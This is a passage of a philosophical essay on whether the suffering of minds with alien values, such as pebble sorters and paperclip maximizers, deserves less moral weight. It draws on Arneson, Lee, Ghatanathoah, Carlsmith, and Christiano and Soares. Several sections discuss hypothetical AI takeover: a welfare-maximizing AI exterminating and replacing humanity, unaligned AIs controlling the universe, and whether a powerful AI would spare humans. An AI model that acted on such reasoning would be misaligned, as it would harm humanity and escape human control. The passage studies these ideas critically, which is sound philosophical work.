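Nozick also suggested that the difference between humans and animals might lie in a pattern too complex to put into a short formula. He could be right, since many real differences are hard to state. But Arneson replies that an antisemite could defend discrimination in the same way, by claiming that Jews occupy a different place in an intricate pattern. If people can appeal to differences they can't describe, we have no way to tell a good reason from a prejudice.

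### The same rule in the hands of a stronger alien

In the usual version of the next test, humans are the less intelligent species. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) describes a thought experiment that opponents of animal research have borrowed from science fiction. The Gorgons are so far ahead of us that our greatest cities are like ant mounds to them. If our superior intelligence entitles us to experiment on animals, theirs seems to entitle them to experiment on us. Nozick made the same argument about eating meat.

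Williams questions whether the argument works even against people who rely on intelligence. A meat-eater might think that an animal's absolute level of understanding matters, not how far it falls below the eater's. Humans could then be above the relevant level, however clever the Gorgons are.

A similarity weighter cannot use this reply, because similarity is always similarity to someone. Suppose the Gorgons' values are as remote from ours as the sorters' are, and the Gorgons give us a weight of 0.01. With the same harms as before, a Gorgon would let a human suffer fifty years of torture to spare just over 1 million Gorgons a speck each. The Gorgon would be applying the weighter's own rule correctly, so the victim could bargain or beg, but could not accuse it of ignoring anything the rule tells it to consider.

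The weighter can accept this and remain consistent. A judge who thinks that h-right and p-right are the only kinds of right can say that the torture is wrong by human standards and permissible by the Gorgons', and can fight the Gorgons anyway, as Stirner fought the tiger. A belief in equal consideration wouldn't protect us from Gorgons who rejected it either. But the test does show that the rule leaves a victim with no objection that holds by the Gorgons' standards, which matters most when the stronger party is willing to listen. Yudkowsky's sorters, for example, stopped a nuclear war because of a good argument about heaps.

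The weighter might prefer a version in which everyone, including the Gorgons, measures similarity to humans, so that the Gorgons would be wrong to discount us. Gorgons would then have to give humans more weight than they give each other, and the weighter can't justify this by appealing to loyalty or to each judge's own values. The weighter would have to say that humans have a special importance that every mind should recognise, which Williams was careful not to claim.

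### People with unusual values

Anyone who ranks humans above animals because of their mental abilities faces what Arneson calls the "Singer Problem". These abilities vary by degree, so the reasoning that puts humans above chimpanzees also seems to put a genius above everyone else. Solving the problem requires a principle that gives all humans the same status and ranks them above animals.

People's values also differ by degree. Suppose a judge rates a friend's similarity at 0.95 and a hermit's at 0.6, because the hermit has given up friendship, comfort and ambition. Under the proportional rule, torturing three such friends is worse than torturing four such hermits (2.85 against 2.4). Yet the hermit may have done nothing wrong and may be a better person than the judge. Political opponents, religious minorities and people from distant cultures would also count for less than the judge, who would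 keep full weight.

Arneson considers whether the problem arises because philosophers have concentrated on intelligence. Perhaps we value humans partly for their sympathy, friendliness and love, which would explain why brilliant but ruthless aliens in science fiction seem to have a lower status. This proposal is close to weighting by moral similarity, and it faces the same problem because people differ in kindness as well as in cleverness. Arneson remarks that he compares as badly with Mother Teresas as he does with Einsteins.

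A plateau, which gives full weight to everyone above some degree of similarity, would stop the slide. John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice*. He held that people are entitled to equal basic rights if they have a sufficient capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good (an idea of what is worth pursuing in life). Having more than the minimum does not entitle anyone to greater rights.

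The driving test has a rationale, because it is meant to keep dangerous drivers off the road and a driver who passes is safe enough. Arneson finds no comparable rationale in Rawls. He has a similar worry about Kantian views, which give equal status to every being capable of rational agency. He compares them to a view on which moral status depends on height and everyone over six feet belongs to the top class. If being taller makes someone more important, it's unclear why the effect should stop at six feet. Making the boundary gradual would not explain why differences matter below it and not above it. A similarity weighter has the same difficulty, because if closeness to the judge's values is a good reason to give someone more weight, the friend should get more than the hermit.

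The plateau also needs to be low enough to include every human. The human who lives for prime-numbered heaps has the same values as the sorter, so any cut-off based on values must treat them alike. If it excludes them, fifty years of torture count for little or nothing even though the victim is human, and if it includes them, the sorter gets full weight and the discount disappears. The judge could make an exception for humans, but would then be relying on species again.

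The judge may reply that no such human exists, and that the plateau only has to include actual people. It could probably include them all, since even very unusual people tend to share most of their values with everyone else. But then equality among humans depends on how their values happen to be distributed. A brain injury or a lifetime in an extreme cult could move someone off the plateau, and the judge would have to conclude that this person's agony had become less important.

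An all-or-nothing feature would avoid having to choose a point on a scale. Arneson discusses Harry Frankfurt's proposal that persons differ from other beings in having desires about which of their desires should move them to act. He imagines two kinds of deer, alike except that one occasionally feels a brief revulsion at its desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. This extra desire hardly seems enough to make a deer a person. For values, the simplest all-or-nothing test is whether a being shares any value with the judge. The sorter and the maximizer would both pass, because by stipulation each wants its agony to end for its own sake.

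Arneson finds no solution that satisfies him, and he counts this as a modest advantage for utilitarianism. If equal interests count equally, no one has to decide who belongs in the top class. Beings with richer mental lives may still have more to gain or lose, but that difference is part of *h*, which is the same for every victim in the torture case.

### Whether requiring sentience is a prejudice too

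A similarity weighter can reply that Singer is open to the same accusation. Singer refuses to favour humans, but he gives no weight to anything that lacks consciousness. Shelly Kagan has argued that this makes Singer a "sentientist", and that if speciesism is a mere prejudice, so is sentientism. Almost everyone feels that both sentience and being human matter morally. If everyone has to draw a line somewhere, perhaps the similarity weighter's line is no worse than Singer's.

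Lee (2022) argues in *Speciesism and Sentientism* that we can reject speciesism without rejecting sentientism. The standard argument against speciesism is that it violates the principle of equal consideration, because a speciesist says that a human's pain matters more than an octopus's equally bad pain.

A matching argument against sentientism would have to define it as the view that conscious beings' interests matter more than the equal interests of beings without consciousness. Lee thinks this definition is wrong because it presupposes that beings without consciousness have interests, which most sentientists deny. He prefers to define sentientism as the view that consciousness is what makes something capable of having interests. On this definition, a sentientist who ignores a rock is not discounting its welfare, because the rock has none.

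Speciesism and sentientism also differ in whether the beings they discount clearly have interests. Nearly everyone agrees that some animals can be harmed, so a speciesist has to give less weight to interests that clearly exist. Sentientism discounts beings without consciousness, and none of these clearly has interests, though a minority of philosophers think that plants or corporations do. Someone who wants to reject sentientism therefore has more to establish than someone who wants to reject speciesism, though Lee does not claim that this proves sentientism.

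This answers the similarity weighter's accusation. A sentientist makes a claim about the harm, *h*, while the weighter makes one about its weight, *w*. The sorter feels its torture as keenly as a human would, so a sentientist has no reason to count it for less. Anyone who still gives it a weight of 0.01 has to reject equal consideration. Lee assumes that principle without arguing for it, so his paper cannot refute a weighter who rejects it. He also mentions two challenges to the principle, that deserved suffering matters less and that harm to the worse off matters more. Neither supports a discount, because the sorter has done nothing to deserve its torture and someone facing fifty years of it is about as badly off as anyone could be.

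An unfeeling paperclip maximizer would be a harder case for the sentientist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that frustrating a being's desires can harm it even if it has no experiences. A sentientist who accepted this but still ignored the maximizer's losses because it feels nothing would be discounting real interests, just as a speciesist does. To avoid this, the sentientist has to show that the maximizer has no interests.

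## Creating alien minds and harming those that exist

In the torture case, the pebble sorter already exists, and the only question is whether it will suffer. Some people come to accept similarity weighting by imagining a future in which creatures like the sorter have replaced humanity. That future seems bad even if all its inhabitants are content. One explanation is that the welfare of alien minds counts for little, which would mean that the tortured sorter's welfare counts for little too.

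### Replacing humans with creatures that are easier to please

Ghatanathoah assumes that people will one day be able to create creatures with almost any desires. Conventional utilitarians want as much welfare as possible, and some of these creatures would be easier to satisfy than humans. An AI that maximized welfare would therefore exterminate humanity and replace it, either with creatures whose desires are easy to satisfy, if it maximized satisfied preferences, or with creatures that are easy to make happy, if it maximized happiness. Ghatanathoah thinks either outcome would be terrible, and concludes in *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* that a moral theory must rank the complex values humans have, which he calls "humane values", above a desire to maximize one thing. A world with less total welfare could then be better than a world with more, if its inhabitants had humane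 values and the other world's inhabitants cared only about paperclips or pleasure.

The first step is plausible if welfare adds up. Suppose that the resources one human needs would support 200 pebble sorters, each as well off as the human. The sorters would then have 200 times as much welfare in total. *Totalism, Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion* makes a similar argument about real animals. Species differ in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare, so filling the world with an enormous number of animals might produce the largest total. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* applies the idea to software. It quotes Robert Nozick on "utility monsters", which gain so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing us all to them. Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but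 we can imagine a population millions of times larger without that difficulty.

Not everyone accepts the second step, that replacement would be terrible. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a total utilitarian who wants a universe full of happy beings should not see AIs that don't share our preferences as clearly worse than the alternatives, because total utilitarianism is impartial about what the happy beings prefer. Replacement looks much worse to someone who wants the human species to survive for its own sake, or who prioritizes people alive now.

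Replacement begins with killing every living human, so even if it would be terrible, the reason may have nothing to do with the newcomers' values. In the comments, Ghatanathoah himself objects to the killing. He finds it much worse for a theory to recommend killing someone and creating a slightly happier person than to recommend a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

We can test whether values matter too by imagining an empty planet with room for either humans or a larger number of happy sorters. Nobody has to die in either case, but many people would still rather create the humans. One of Ghatanathoah's readers suggested that this is because we are humans and want more of ourselves. Ghatanathoah answered that he was not attached to the species. If he had to create either an AI with human-like values or a human sociopath, he would choose the AI, and not only because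 the sociopath might hurt someone.

### Duties to creatures with simple values

Ghatanathoah holds that it is good to increase the welfare of creatures with simple values, such as a paperclip maximizer, and bad to decrease it. This is part of why he opposes creating them, since we would then have to look after them with resources that creatures with humane values could have used. He makes exceptions for companion animals, when their benefit to humans outweighs the resources they use, and for cases where the only alternative is no creatures at all.

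In the comments on *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, he suggests asking, before creating a creature, whether it has humane values and whether it will live a good life without doing excessive harm to others. If either answer is no, creating it is not good unless the benefits to others are large enough. But once the creature exists, its welfare counts along with everyone else's. He says that existing animals and humans have equal moral significance, or that humans have somewhat more if they are capable of greater welfare, which is a difference in *h*.

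One reader recognized similar priorities in himself and disliked them. They reminded him of a ruler who wants more happy nobles and looks after the peasants mainly because their misery would spoil things for the nobles. Ghatanathoah replied that his examples were about whom to create, and that deciding not to create someone is not rude to anybody. He compared his concern to a switch that flips from "cynical" to "loving and compassionate" when he learns that a person exists or is certain to exist.

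He also considered giving humane values extra weight in the sum. He found the implications for animals distasteful, and he noticed that the extra weight might not prevent replacement. If there are 200 sorters for each human and a sorter's welfare has 0.01 times the weight of a human's, the sorters' welfare counts for twice as much as the human's, so the AI would still replace humanity. The sorters' weight would have to be below 0.005 to prevent this, and lower still if sorters needed fewer resources. At 0.005, only 500,000 human dust specks would balance the torture of a sorter, instead of the 100 million under equal consideration. A weight low enough to prevent replacement would therefore also remove most of the protection for existing sorters.

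A low weight also makes it easier to create alien minds carelessly. Anyone who creates a million sorters and gives them full weight has a million new claims on their resources, but someone who gives them a weight of 0.01 could mostly neglect them.

### The switch labelled "pleasure" and "pain"

*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a post by Lila on the Effective Altruism Forum, also begins with future minds. Wireheaders stimulate the brain's reward system directly instead of doing the things that normally trigger it. Many people hope our descendants will be vastly happier than we are, perhaps as software, and others fear they will suffer on an enormous scale. Lila raises a third possibility, that their lives will be neither good nor bad.

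Lila first argues that it is hard to tell whether a very alien mind is happy. We might not trust its answers, and it might have nothing like our brain chemistry. One solution is to equate happiness with the satisfaction of the mind's reward function, which measures how well it is doing by its own standards. A paperclip maximizer would then be happy whenever it made paperclips, but few people think a universe full of paperclips would be wonderful. For anyone who does, Lila gives the example of an electrical switch with two positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain", where hardly anyone would care which way it was set.

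Lila concludes that satisfying reward functions is not enough to create value, and proposes to value the experiences of animals and other beings only to the extent that they resemble human experience. The first conclusion follows from the examples, but the proposal needs further argument. The switch has no experiences, so a judge who gives every experience equal weight would also ignore it. Its *h* is zero, so we learn nothing about what *w* should be for a being that does have experiences.

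A small change to the example separates the two explanations. Suppose that moving the switch to "pain" really made it feel agony as intense as a tortured human's. Leaving it in that position would be cruel, even though the switch would still look nothing like a person and have no values. The original switch gives no reason for concern because it feels no pain.

Even Lila's proposal, taken literally, does not support discounting the sorter's pain because of what it values. The proposal compares experiences, and by stipulation the sorter's agony is as intense as a human's. Lila could give less weight to the thrill the sorter gets from a heap of 103 pebbles, which may be nothing like anything we feel. But comparing one experience at a time gives little reason to discount the torture. To reach a weight of 0.01, a judge would have to compare whole minds and explain why differences in what the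 sorter enjoys make its pain less important.

Lila does consider comparing whole minds, in a part of the post marked as speculation. Lila suggests that when people call something conscious, they mean it is similar to their own mind. This fits the common view that animals are less conscious than humans and plants are not conscious. It also implies that someone in sub-Saharan Africa is less conscious than one of Lila's fellow Americans, which Lila is very reluctant to accept. One consolation is that most humans are so alike that the effect would be negligible.

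Defining consciousness as similarity to our own minds makes a being's consciousness depend on who is judging it. A tortured human would be fully conscious according to a human neighbour but barely conscious according to a pebble sorter, although the pain would be the same. Similarity is better understood as evidence of consciousness, as when a vet takes a dog's yelp as a sign of pain.

One commenter tested the proposal with aliens who feel pain when stabbed but have never felt anything like the pain of burning or drowning. If they valued only experiences like their own, they would try to prevent stabbings but see no reason to save a human from a fire. The commenter thought they would be making a mistake. Lila had already discussed a milder case, in which aliens saw no value in human love or humour, and had said that they would only have different values from ours and that nobody could show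 them to be objectively wrong. This is the subjectivist's defence again, and it is consistent, but it loses the support that the switch seemed to offer, because these aliens are ignoring a burning person rather than an empty reward function.

Another commenter accepted the point about reward functions but rejected the rest. He thought a reward system was probably necessary for sentience but not sufficient, and Lila agreed. He added that if a paperclipper could suffer, he would want it not to, because "pain is bad no matter who has it." Lila doubted that the question of whether it feels pain is exactly empirical, and thought that, intuitively, it would not feel pain in a way we would morally value. Lila's reply conflates doubt about *h* with doubt about *w*, and the switch gives us grounds only for doubt about *h*.

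### Is a paperclipper better than nothing?

*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong by the user DataPacRat, offers readers two options, and humans die in both. Under A, all life and sapience in the solar system, and presumably in the universe, dies except for one sapient AI that makes paperclips. Under B, the AI dies too. Readers who choose A must then compare the paperclipper with a single bacterium, a self-sustaining population of trilobites, a population of australopithecines and so on, until they find something of equal value.

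Some readers chose A for reasons unrelated to the AI's welfare. One saw the paperclips as a memorial to humanity, since they are a human invention, and would have preferred the AI to the trilobites but not to the australopithecines. Another liked that a descendant of humanity would solve hard problems in physics and logistics. Many who chose B worried that the AI would prevent life from evolving again. One was tempted by B because admitting that a paperclipper had any value might commit him to preferring very many of them to a few humans.

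The commenter who gave the most systematic answer scored the paperclipper on several theories of welfare. They suggested using a weighted mixture of moral accounts, either because we are unsure which is right or because we have several moral impulses to balance. The paperclipper could do reasonably well on desire theories, because it can get what it wants, and on objective list theories. It could also do well on perfectionism about scientific, technical and philosophical achievement. Hedonism could count for or against it, depending on which mental architecture is best for making paperclips. The commenter concluded that, leaving aside its effects on other life, the paperclipper is better than nothing but far short of the best use of the same resources.

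One reply was that desires can go unsatisfied. A paperclipper that had converted the whole accessible universe might still long to convert other universes it couldn't reach, and its life might then be worse than nothing. Another critic doubted that what we value in human learning and growth would carry over to such a mind. The reply about unsatisfied desires doesn't support discounting the paperclipper, because the paperclipper's frustration can make the world worse only if its welfare counts.

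A different defender of B thought the paperclipper's life was not worth living. He said he would judge this by considering whether he would enjoy living it himself, and that the paperclipper's own opinion mattered to him, "but not all that much." Someone objected that a person who likes chocolate ice cream can still buy strawberry for a friend. He replied that a friend who asks for cocaine was a better comparison. Perhaps he is right that some satisfied desires are worthless. But he would not enjoy fifty years of torture either, so by his own standard the torture makes the paperclipper's life even worse.

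Readers were therefore divided over whether the paperclipper's existence was good, bad or neutral, but none of these answers settles whether hurting the paperclipper would be bad. We could add an option C, in which the AI survives but spends fifty years in agony that makes no difference to the number of paperclips. Someone who thinks the paperclipper's existence has no value can still rank C below both A and B. Because the AI already exists, choosing B means killing it rather than declining to create it, so a reader might choose A only because they object to killing.

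### A million happy sorters and one tortured sorter

Deciding which minds to create is different from deciding how to treat the minds that exist. For example, a couple who see no reason to have a third child don't think a third child's pain would matter less than that of the other two.

Suppose someone places no value on creating a million happy pebble sorters but gives full weight to the torture of one existing sorter. The torture does 100 million units of harm, as before, and each new sorter's life would be worth 50 million units. The table compares this person with two judges who add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, one using equal weights and one giving sorters a weight of 0.01.

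| Event | Adds all welfare equally | Adds all welfare, sorters at 0.01 | No value for creating sorters, full weight for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million happy sorters come into existence | +50 trillion | +500 billion | 0 |
| One existing sorter suffers the torture | −100 million | −1 million | −100 million |
| Both | about +50 trillion | about +500 billion | −100 million |

If creating the million sorters required torturing the one, both judges who add up all welfare would allow it. The similarity weighter's discount cancels out whenever only sorters are affected. The third judge would refuse and, unlike the similarity weighter, would also prevent the torture if the alternative were dust specks in the eyes of 5 million humans.

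So the judge who sees no value in a future full of pebble sorters protects the existing sorter better than someone who gives less moral weight to minds unlike their own. Someone who dislikes the idea of a universe of pebble heaps can take the judge's position without discounting anyone's agony.

### What this requires of population ethics

As *Population Ethics* explains, utilitarians agree that we should promote the sum of well-being when the number of people who will ever exist is fixed. They disagree about whether adding people with good lives makes the world better. The third judge says that adding sorters doesn't make it better, and can defend this in two ways.

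One view is person-affecting, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. A happy sorter that we never create misses nothing. Creating a million happy humans likewise has no value in itself. The other is a view like Ghatanathoah's, on which creating creatures with humane values is good and creating sorters is neutral. On this view, similarity of values affects the value of adding a being to the world but leaves *w* at 1 for every being in it.

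Both views have trouble with the quality of the new lives. Suppose we can create no sorter, a sorter with a life worth 10 million units, or the same sorter with a life worth 50 million. If creating a happy sorter is neutral, creating either life seems exactly as good as creating no sorter, so the two must be equally good. But the second life is plainly better for the sorter. The judge can reply that creating the sorter and not creating it are not comparable, rather than equally good. In that case, though, creating a sorter may cancel out real harms. If adding a happy sorter and slightly hurting someone else is also not comparable with doing neither, the judge can't call the combination worse, even though it includes a harm and nothing the judge counts as a benefit.

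A commenter on *The problem with person-affecting views* was willing to accept some inconsistency of this kind. He found it harder to believe that the goals of people who exist now, which vary greatly from person to person, have almost no bearing on how the future should go. Caring about those goals is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the contradiction or protect the future sorter from a creator who chooses the worse life.

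Another difficulty is that misery must count against creating a being even though happiness does not count in favour. The judge would surely object to creating a sorter only to torture it. Suppose that one of the million new sorters will, by bad luck, have a life as bad as fifty years of torture. The other 999,999 happy lives count for nothing, so creating the million is bad. The same reasoning applies to human children on a person-affecting view with this asymmetry, because every large generation includes some people whose lives are terrible.

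The philosopher Johann Frick defends the asymmetry by comparing creating people to making promises. We have no reason to make a promise just to keep it, but we do have reason not to make a promise that we will break. The comparison is a good explanation of why misery and happiness might count differently, but we can't use it to work out how many happy lives would justify the risk of a miserable one.

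Ghatanathoah faces a version of the problem because he thinks it would be bad to create humans with 50 units of welfare if this also meant creating animals with −75. One reader objected that this view implies it would have been better if life had never appeared on Earth, given how much wild animals suffer. Ghatanathoah replied that the balance should improve as humans spread into space, and that the daily lives of wild animals may be closer to neutral than to mostly painful. Both replies are guesses about the facts, so the objection would stand if they were wrong.

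He himself worried that his preferences were circular. He would rather create humans with 50 units than animals with 100. He also thought it would be good to create animals with 100 units together with other animals at −75, since the total is 25. Given his first preference, replacing the happy animals with humans at 50 should be an improvement. But he considered the result, humans at 50 and animals at −75, worse than creating nobody.

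Ghatanathoah later decided that he had confused not creating happy humans with harming humans who already exist. He would create a person with a lifetime welfare of 100 rather than one with 95, but he would not kill a living person with 95 to make room for one with 100. The distinction is right, but it does not break the circle, because none of the populations in the example exists yet. He still has to give up one of the judgements. The third judge gives up the idea that happy animals can make up for suffering ones. If happy animals add nothing, the mixed animal population is worth −75 and the population with humans −25, so both are worse than nothing and the circle disappears.

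Ghatanathoah tried to avoid the circle by ruling that a population with negative total welfare is never better than one with a positive total. A commenter pointed out that this makes a decision depend on beings it doesn't affect. Adding one happy human and 50 units of animal suffering would be unacceptable in an otherwise empty universe, but could be acceptable if animals with 100 units of happiness lived in a distant cluster of galaxies. Ghatanathoah replied that he would never condone inflicting large harms on existing animals to create a moderately well-off human. That answers the objection for existing animals, but to answer it for new ones, he needs to drop the rule about totals and judge the added suffering by itself.

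The same commenter objected to any theory on which happy humans always take priority over happy animals, because it implies that creating one happy human is better than creating a trillion happy mice. The third judge accepts something very similar about sorters, and many people will find that view too extreme. They could value creating happy sorters, perhaps a great deal, and still refuse to torture an existing sorter to create more.

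These problems don't arise in the original torture case, because the same sorter and humans exist whichever harm the chooser prevents. Someone who gives more moral weight to beings like themselves therefore needs a reason to discount the sorter's pain that doesn't depend on a theory of which minds to create.

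## Rejecting a being's goals while protecting it from torture

Caring about a being's pain doesn't require helping it get what it wants. People often refuse to help with someone's plans and still try to keep that person from suffering. So not wanting a universe full of pebble heaps isn't a reason to care less about a sorter's pain.

### Sharks, psychopaths and paperclip maximizers

In a LessWrong thread on vegetarianism, a commenter imagined that we had become all-powerful and decided to satisfy the values of every morally relevant being, and asked whether we would leave any out. We could give sharks an endless supply of artificial fish that felt nothing, or change the sharks so they no longer wanted to hunt. The commenter asked the same question about psychopaths, and guessed that few readers would want to satisfy a paperclip maximizer. Someone replied that if beings enjoy causing suffering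 but the suffering is only apparent, their world is no worse than one where they get the same enjoyment from something else. The difficulty would be making sure they never caused real suffering.

The commenter asked only about satisfying a being's values, but we can also keep it from suffering. We have good reasons not to help a serial killer or a maximizer achieve their goals. The killer's goal requires victims, and the maximizer would turn resources that others need into something most people find worthless. But these reasons don't justify leaving either of them in pain, just as a prison doctor can set a murderer's broken arm without helping him murder anyone.

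The formula for total badness could also include a weight, *g*, for how far a being achieves its goals, apart from any effect on its welfare. A judge can set *g* to zero for pebble heaps and keep *w*, the weight for the sorter's harm, at 1. This judge wouldn't accept a single dust speck in a human eye to double the number of correct heaps in the universe, but would accept 5 million such specks to prevent the sorter's torture, which does 100 million units of harm.

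Yudkowsky takes a similar position on alien minds in general. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that they care about the welfare of minds whose values are nothing like their own. But they refuse to give absolute power to a mind that would make its whole region of the universe the same. They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance, because anyone who wants a varied future has to keep those who would end the variety from controlling it. They can imagine a later civilization that, with safeguards, welcomes a few aliens who care nothing for variety or sentience.

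Other writers would do more for goals they dislike. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes a "cosmopolitan" agent that takes over the universe and spends some of its resources on things it actively dislikes because someone else likes them. Such an agent would presumably build the sorters some heaps. *A reflection on the posts I have written* argues that anyone who denies AIs the freedom to pursue their own goals needs a specific ethical reason beyond the fact that they aren't human. Both arguments support a higher *g*, and a judge can reject them without lowering *w*.

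Desire theorists, who hold that a being's welfare consists in getting what it wants, will object that its welfare and its goals overlap. If melting paperclips harms a maximizer, a judge who gives its welfare full weight has to care about paperclips. One reply is that only some desires affect welfare, such as those about the being's own life. Another is to accept the conclusion and give paperclips some importance for the maximizer's sake, which other beings' needs will usually outweigh. The torture case doesn't depend on which reply is right, because the number of paperclips is the same whether or not the maximizer is tortured.

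Concern for a being's suffering can conflict with concern for its goals. Suppose we can give a paperclip maximizer in agony either a painkiller or enough wire for a billion paperclips, and it begs for the wire. Someone who cares only about its suffering will give it the painkiller, which looks paternalistic. Doctors face a similar choice when a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of a cause. It would be odd to settle the matter by deciding that the agony is unimportant, and neither side needs to do so.

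In practice, keeping a being from its goals may also hurt it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. If the only way to stop a dangerous maximizer were to lock it up in permanent distress, a judge with *w* at 1 would have to count all of that distress, but could still decide that the danger was worse.

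### Carlsmith on being nicer than a paperclip maximizer

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith asks how we should treat agents whose values differ from ours. He thinks discussions of AI risk often make humans and Clippy, the paperclip maximizer, sound alike, as if each just wanted to fill the universe with its favourite stuff. He points out that utilitarians with enough power would, like Clippy, have a reason to replace humanity.

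Carlsmith thinks Clippy lacks niceness, which means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons might outweigh it. A nice agent also helps others on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, and doesn't enslave or oppress them. He thinks the view that we should satisfy every preference equally fails when applied to merely possible people, paperclippers and sadists.

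Carlsmith also relies on boundaries, the norms that let people do as they like with what is theirs. He imagines a sect of humans who are kind, cooperative and law-abiding, and who spend their money on paperclips. A liberal society would treat them much as it treats stamp collectors. Suppose they then become the most powerful group by entirely fair means and turn most of the galaxies into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure territory. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property.

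Respecting others' boundaries does not require tolerating torture. Parents may not abuse a child in the privacy of their own home, and Carlsmith thinks the same should hold for digital minds on a home computer. He would leave a civilization of peaceful paperclippers alone despite its strange goals, even if it contained very little happiness, but he agrees that preventing suffering can justify interfering.

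This doesn't prove that the sorter's weight should be 1. A judge who sets it at 0.01 still gives the sorter some weight, and Carlsmith never says how much is enough. He does argue against basing a discount on a difference in values. He says that if different values were enough to deny AIs that are moral patients a say in the future, the same reasoning could exclude many humans, and the people in charge might eventually include only themselves.

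Carlsmith is also unusually open to tolerating and respecting agents that may not be sentient. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is clear enough to bear so much moral weight. Aliens with a different concept might decide that we lack "schmonsciousness" because our introspection works in the wrong way, and we wouldn't want them to mistreat us for that. He adds that norms of cooperation can work whether or not the other party feels anything. He still needs to exclude things like apples and thermostats, so he tentatively suggests considering agency, cognitive sophistication and whether the being would have been a good partner in other circumstances. A captive sorter meets the last criterion even if it can do nothing for its captors now.

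### Whether humans care what other creatures want

Carlsmith describes how we ought to behave, but it is less clear that humans have this kind of niceness. Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, debated the question on LessWrong because they wanted to know whether a powerful AI would spare humanity. Humans were their only example of a powerful mind dealing with weaker ones.

Christiano argued that humans care at least a little about other agents getting what they want. In his view, people want actual cows to have what the cows want, and don't just like how cows look. People kill cows when it serves some other purpose, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. He estimated that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist.

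Soares doubted this description. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into beings who understood friendship. If humans met a young alien species, he expected them to teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. He also thought that most of the many ways to "satisfy" a weak agent's preferences would turn out badly for the agent; an immature creature, for example, might use a granted wish to ruin itself.

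Christiano replied that if the creatures hated the help, normal people would try something else. He thought some utilitarians might impose help that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask first. Soares moved a little towards the view that an AI might keep humans alive and alter them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* later described the dispute as unresolved.

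Most of their disagreement has little bearing on torture. It may be hard to work out what a sorter would want after long reflection, but it is easy to tell that it wants the agony to stop. Someone who hoped to teach it about friendship would have no reason to let the torture continue in the meantime. But the tiny amount of kindness that Christiano needed for his argument would give the sorter little protection. If we treat that amount, a millionth, as a moral weight, the torture counts as 100 units, and 101 specks suffered by humans outweigh it.

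One commenter thought humans were less benevolent than Christiano supposed, and gave their own attitude to chickens as evidence. They loathed factory farming and would spend a large fraction of their resources to end it. But they would not mind a future without chickens, and would not trade one happy human for infinitely many happy chickens. The earlier judge similarly saw no value in creating happy sorters but would protect an existing one.

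### Caring about a mind without trusting its plans

Christiano has also considered which unaligned AIs, if any, we could be content to leave the universe to. He calls an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. He thinks some unaligned AIs would qualify and others, such as a paperclip maximizer, would not.

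Christiano separates the question of whether an AI is a moral patient from whether we should be happy with what it would choose to do, a distinction that *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* also discusses. He worries that compassionate people will argue, correctly, that we should care about an AI's welfare, and then conclude that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. He compares such an AI to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximizing something like profit. People who weight moral concern by similarity make the same mistake in the other direction. They conclude that the sorter's welfare matters less because we would be unhappy with what it would do with the universe.

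*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues, in reply to Christiano, that people undervalue unaligned AIs because they picture all of them as paperclip maximizers. If that is right, some of these AIs may have goals worth promoting. But we can object to a being's torture even if we find nothing to admire in its goals.

### Cooperating with a paperclip maximizer

Someone who gives a paperclip maximizer no moral weight may still have a reason to treat it well, because it might do something in return. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) isolates this reason. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two criminals separately decide whether to testify against each other. Yudkowsky thought this example was misleading, because most people care at least slightly about the other prisoner. He wanted an opponent whose gains people wouldn't care about, and suggested a paperclip maximizer or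 an alien that only cares about sorting pebbles.

In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a maximizer from another dimension, which wants to turn it into paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize more of the substance, but doing so destroys some of it. A side cooperates if it chooses not to seize more. The two sides have never met and never will again, and the maximizer feels neither pleasure nor pain.

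| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Humans save another billion lives, and the maximizer gets another paperclip. But if both follow this reasoning, they save one billion lives and make one paperclip, when cooperating would have saved two billion lives and made two paperclips.

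A commenter under *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that humanity should defect because its choice has no causal influence on the maximizer's. An alternative, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, is that two players who reason the same way will probably choose the same way, so each should choose what it would like both to choose. Hofstadter (1985) had invited twenty friends to play a one-round dilemma for money because the seemingly logical case for defecting made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky didn't give his own answer in the post, but when a reader assumed he favoured defecting, he replied, "I didn't say I would defect."

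### A captive with nothing to trade

The sorter in the torture case has no substance S and can't reward anyone for sparing it or punish anyone for not doing so. The stipulation that the torture has no further effects also rules out revenge by other sorters. Bargaining therefore gives the chooser no reason to help it.

But its species might have something to offer. Suppose a human chooser can prevent either a sorter's torture or 5 million human specks, while a sorter on a distant planet can prevent either a human's torture or 5 million sorter specks. Both choosers give their own kind a weight of 1 and the other kind 0.01. The table shows the total badness as the human counts it.

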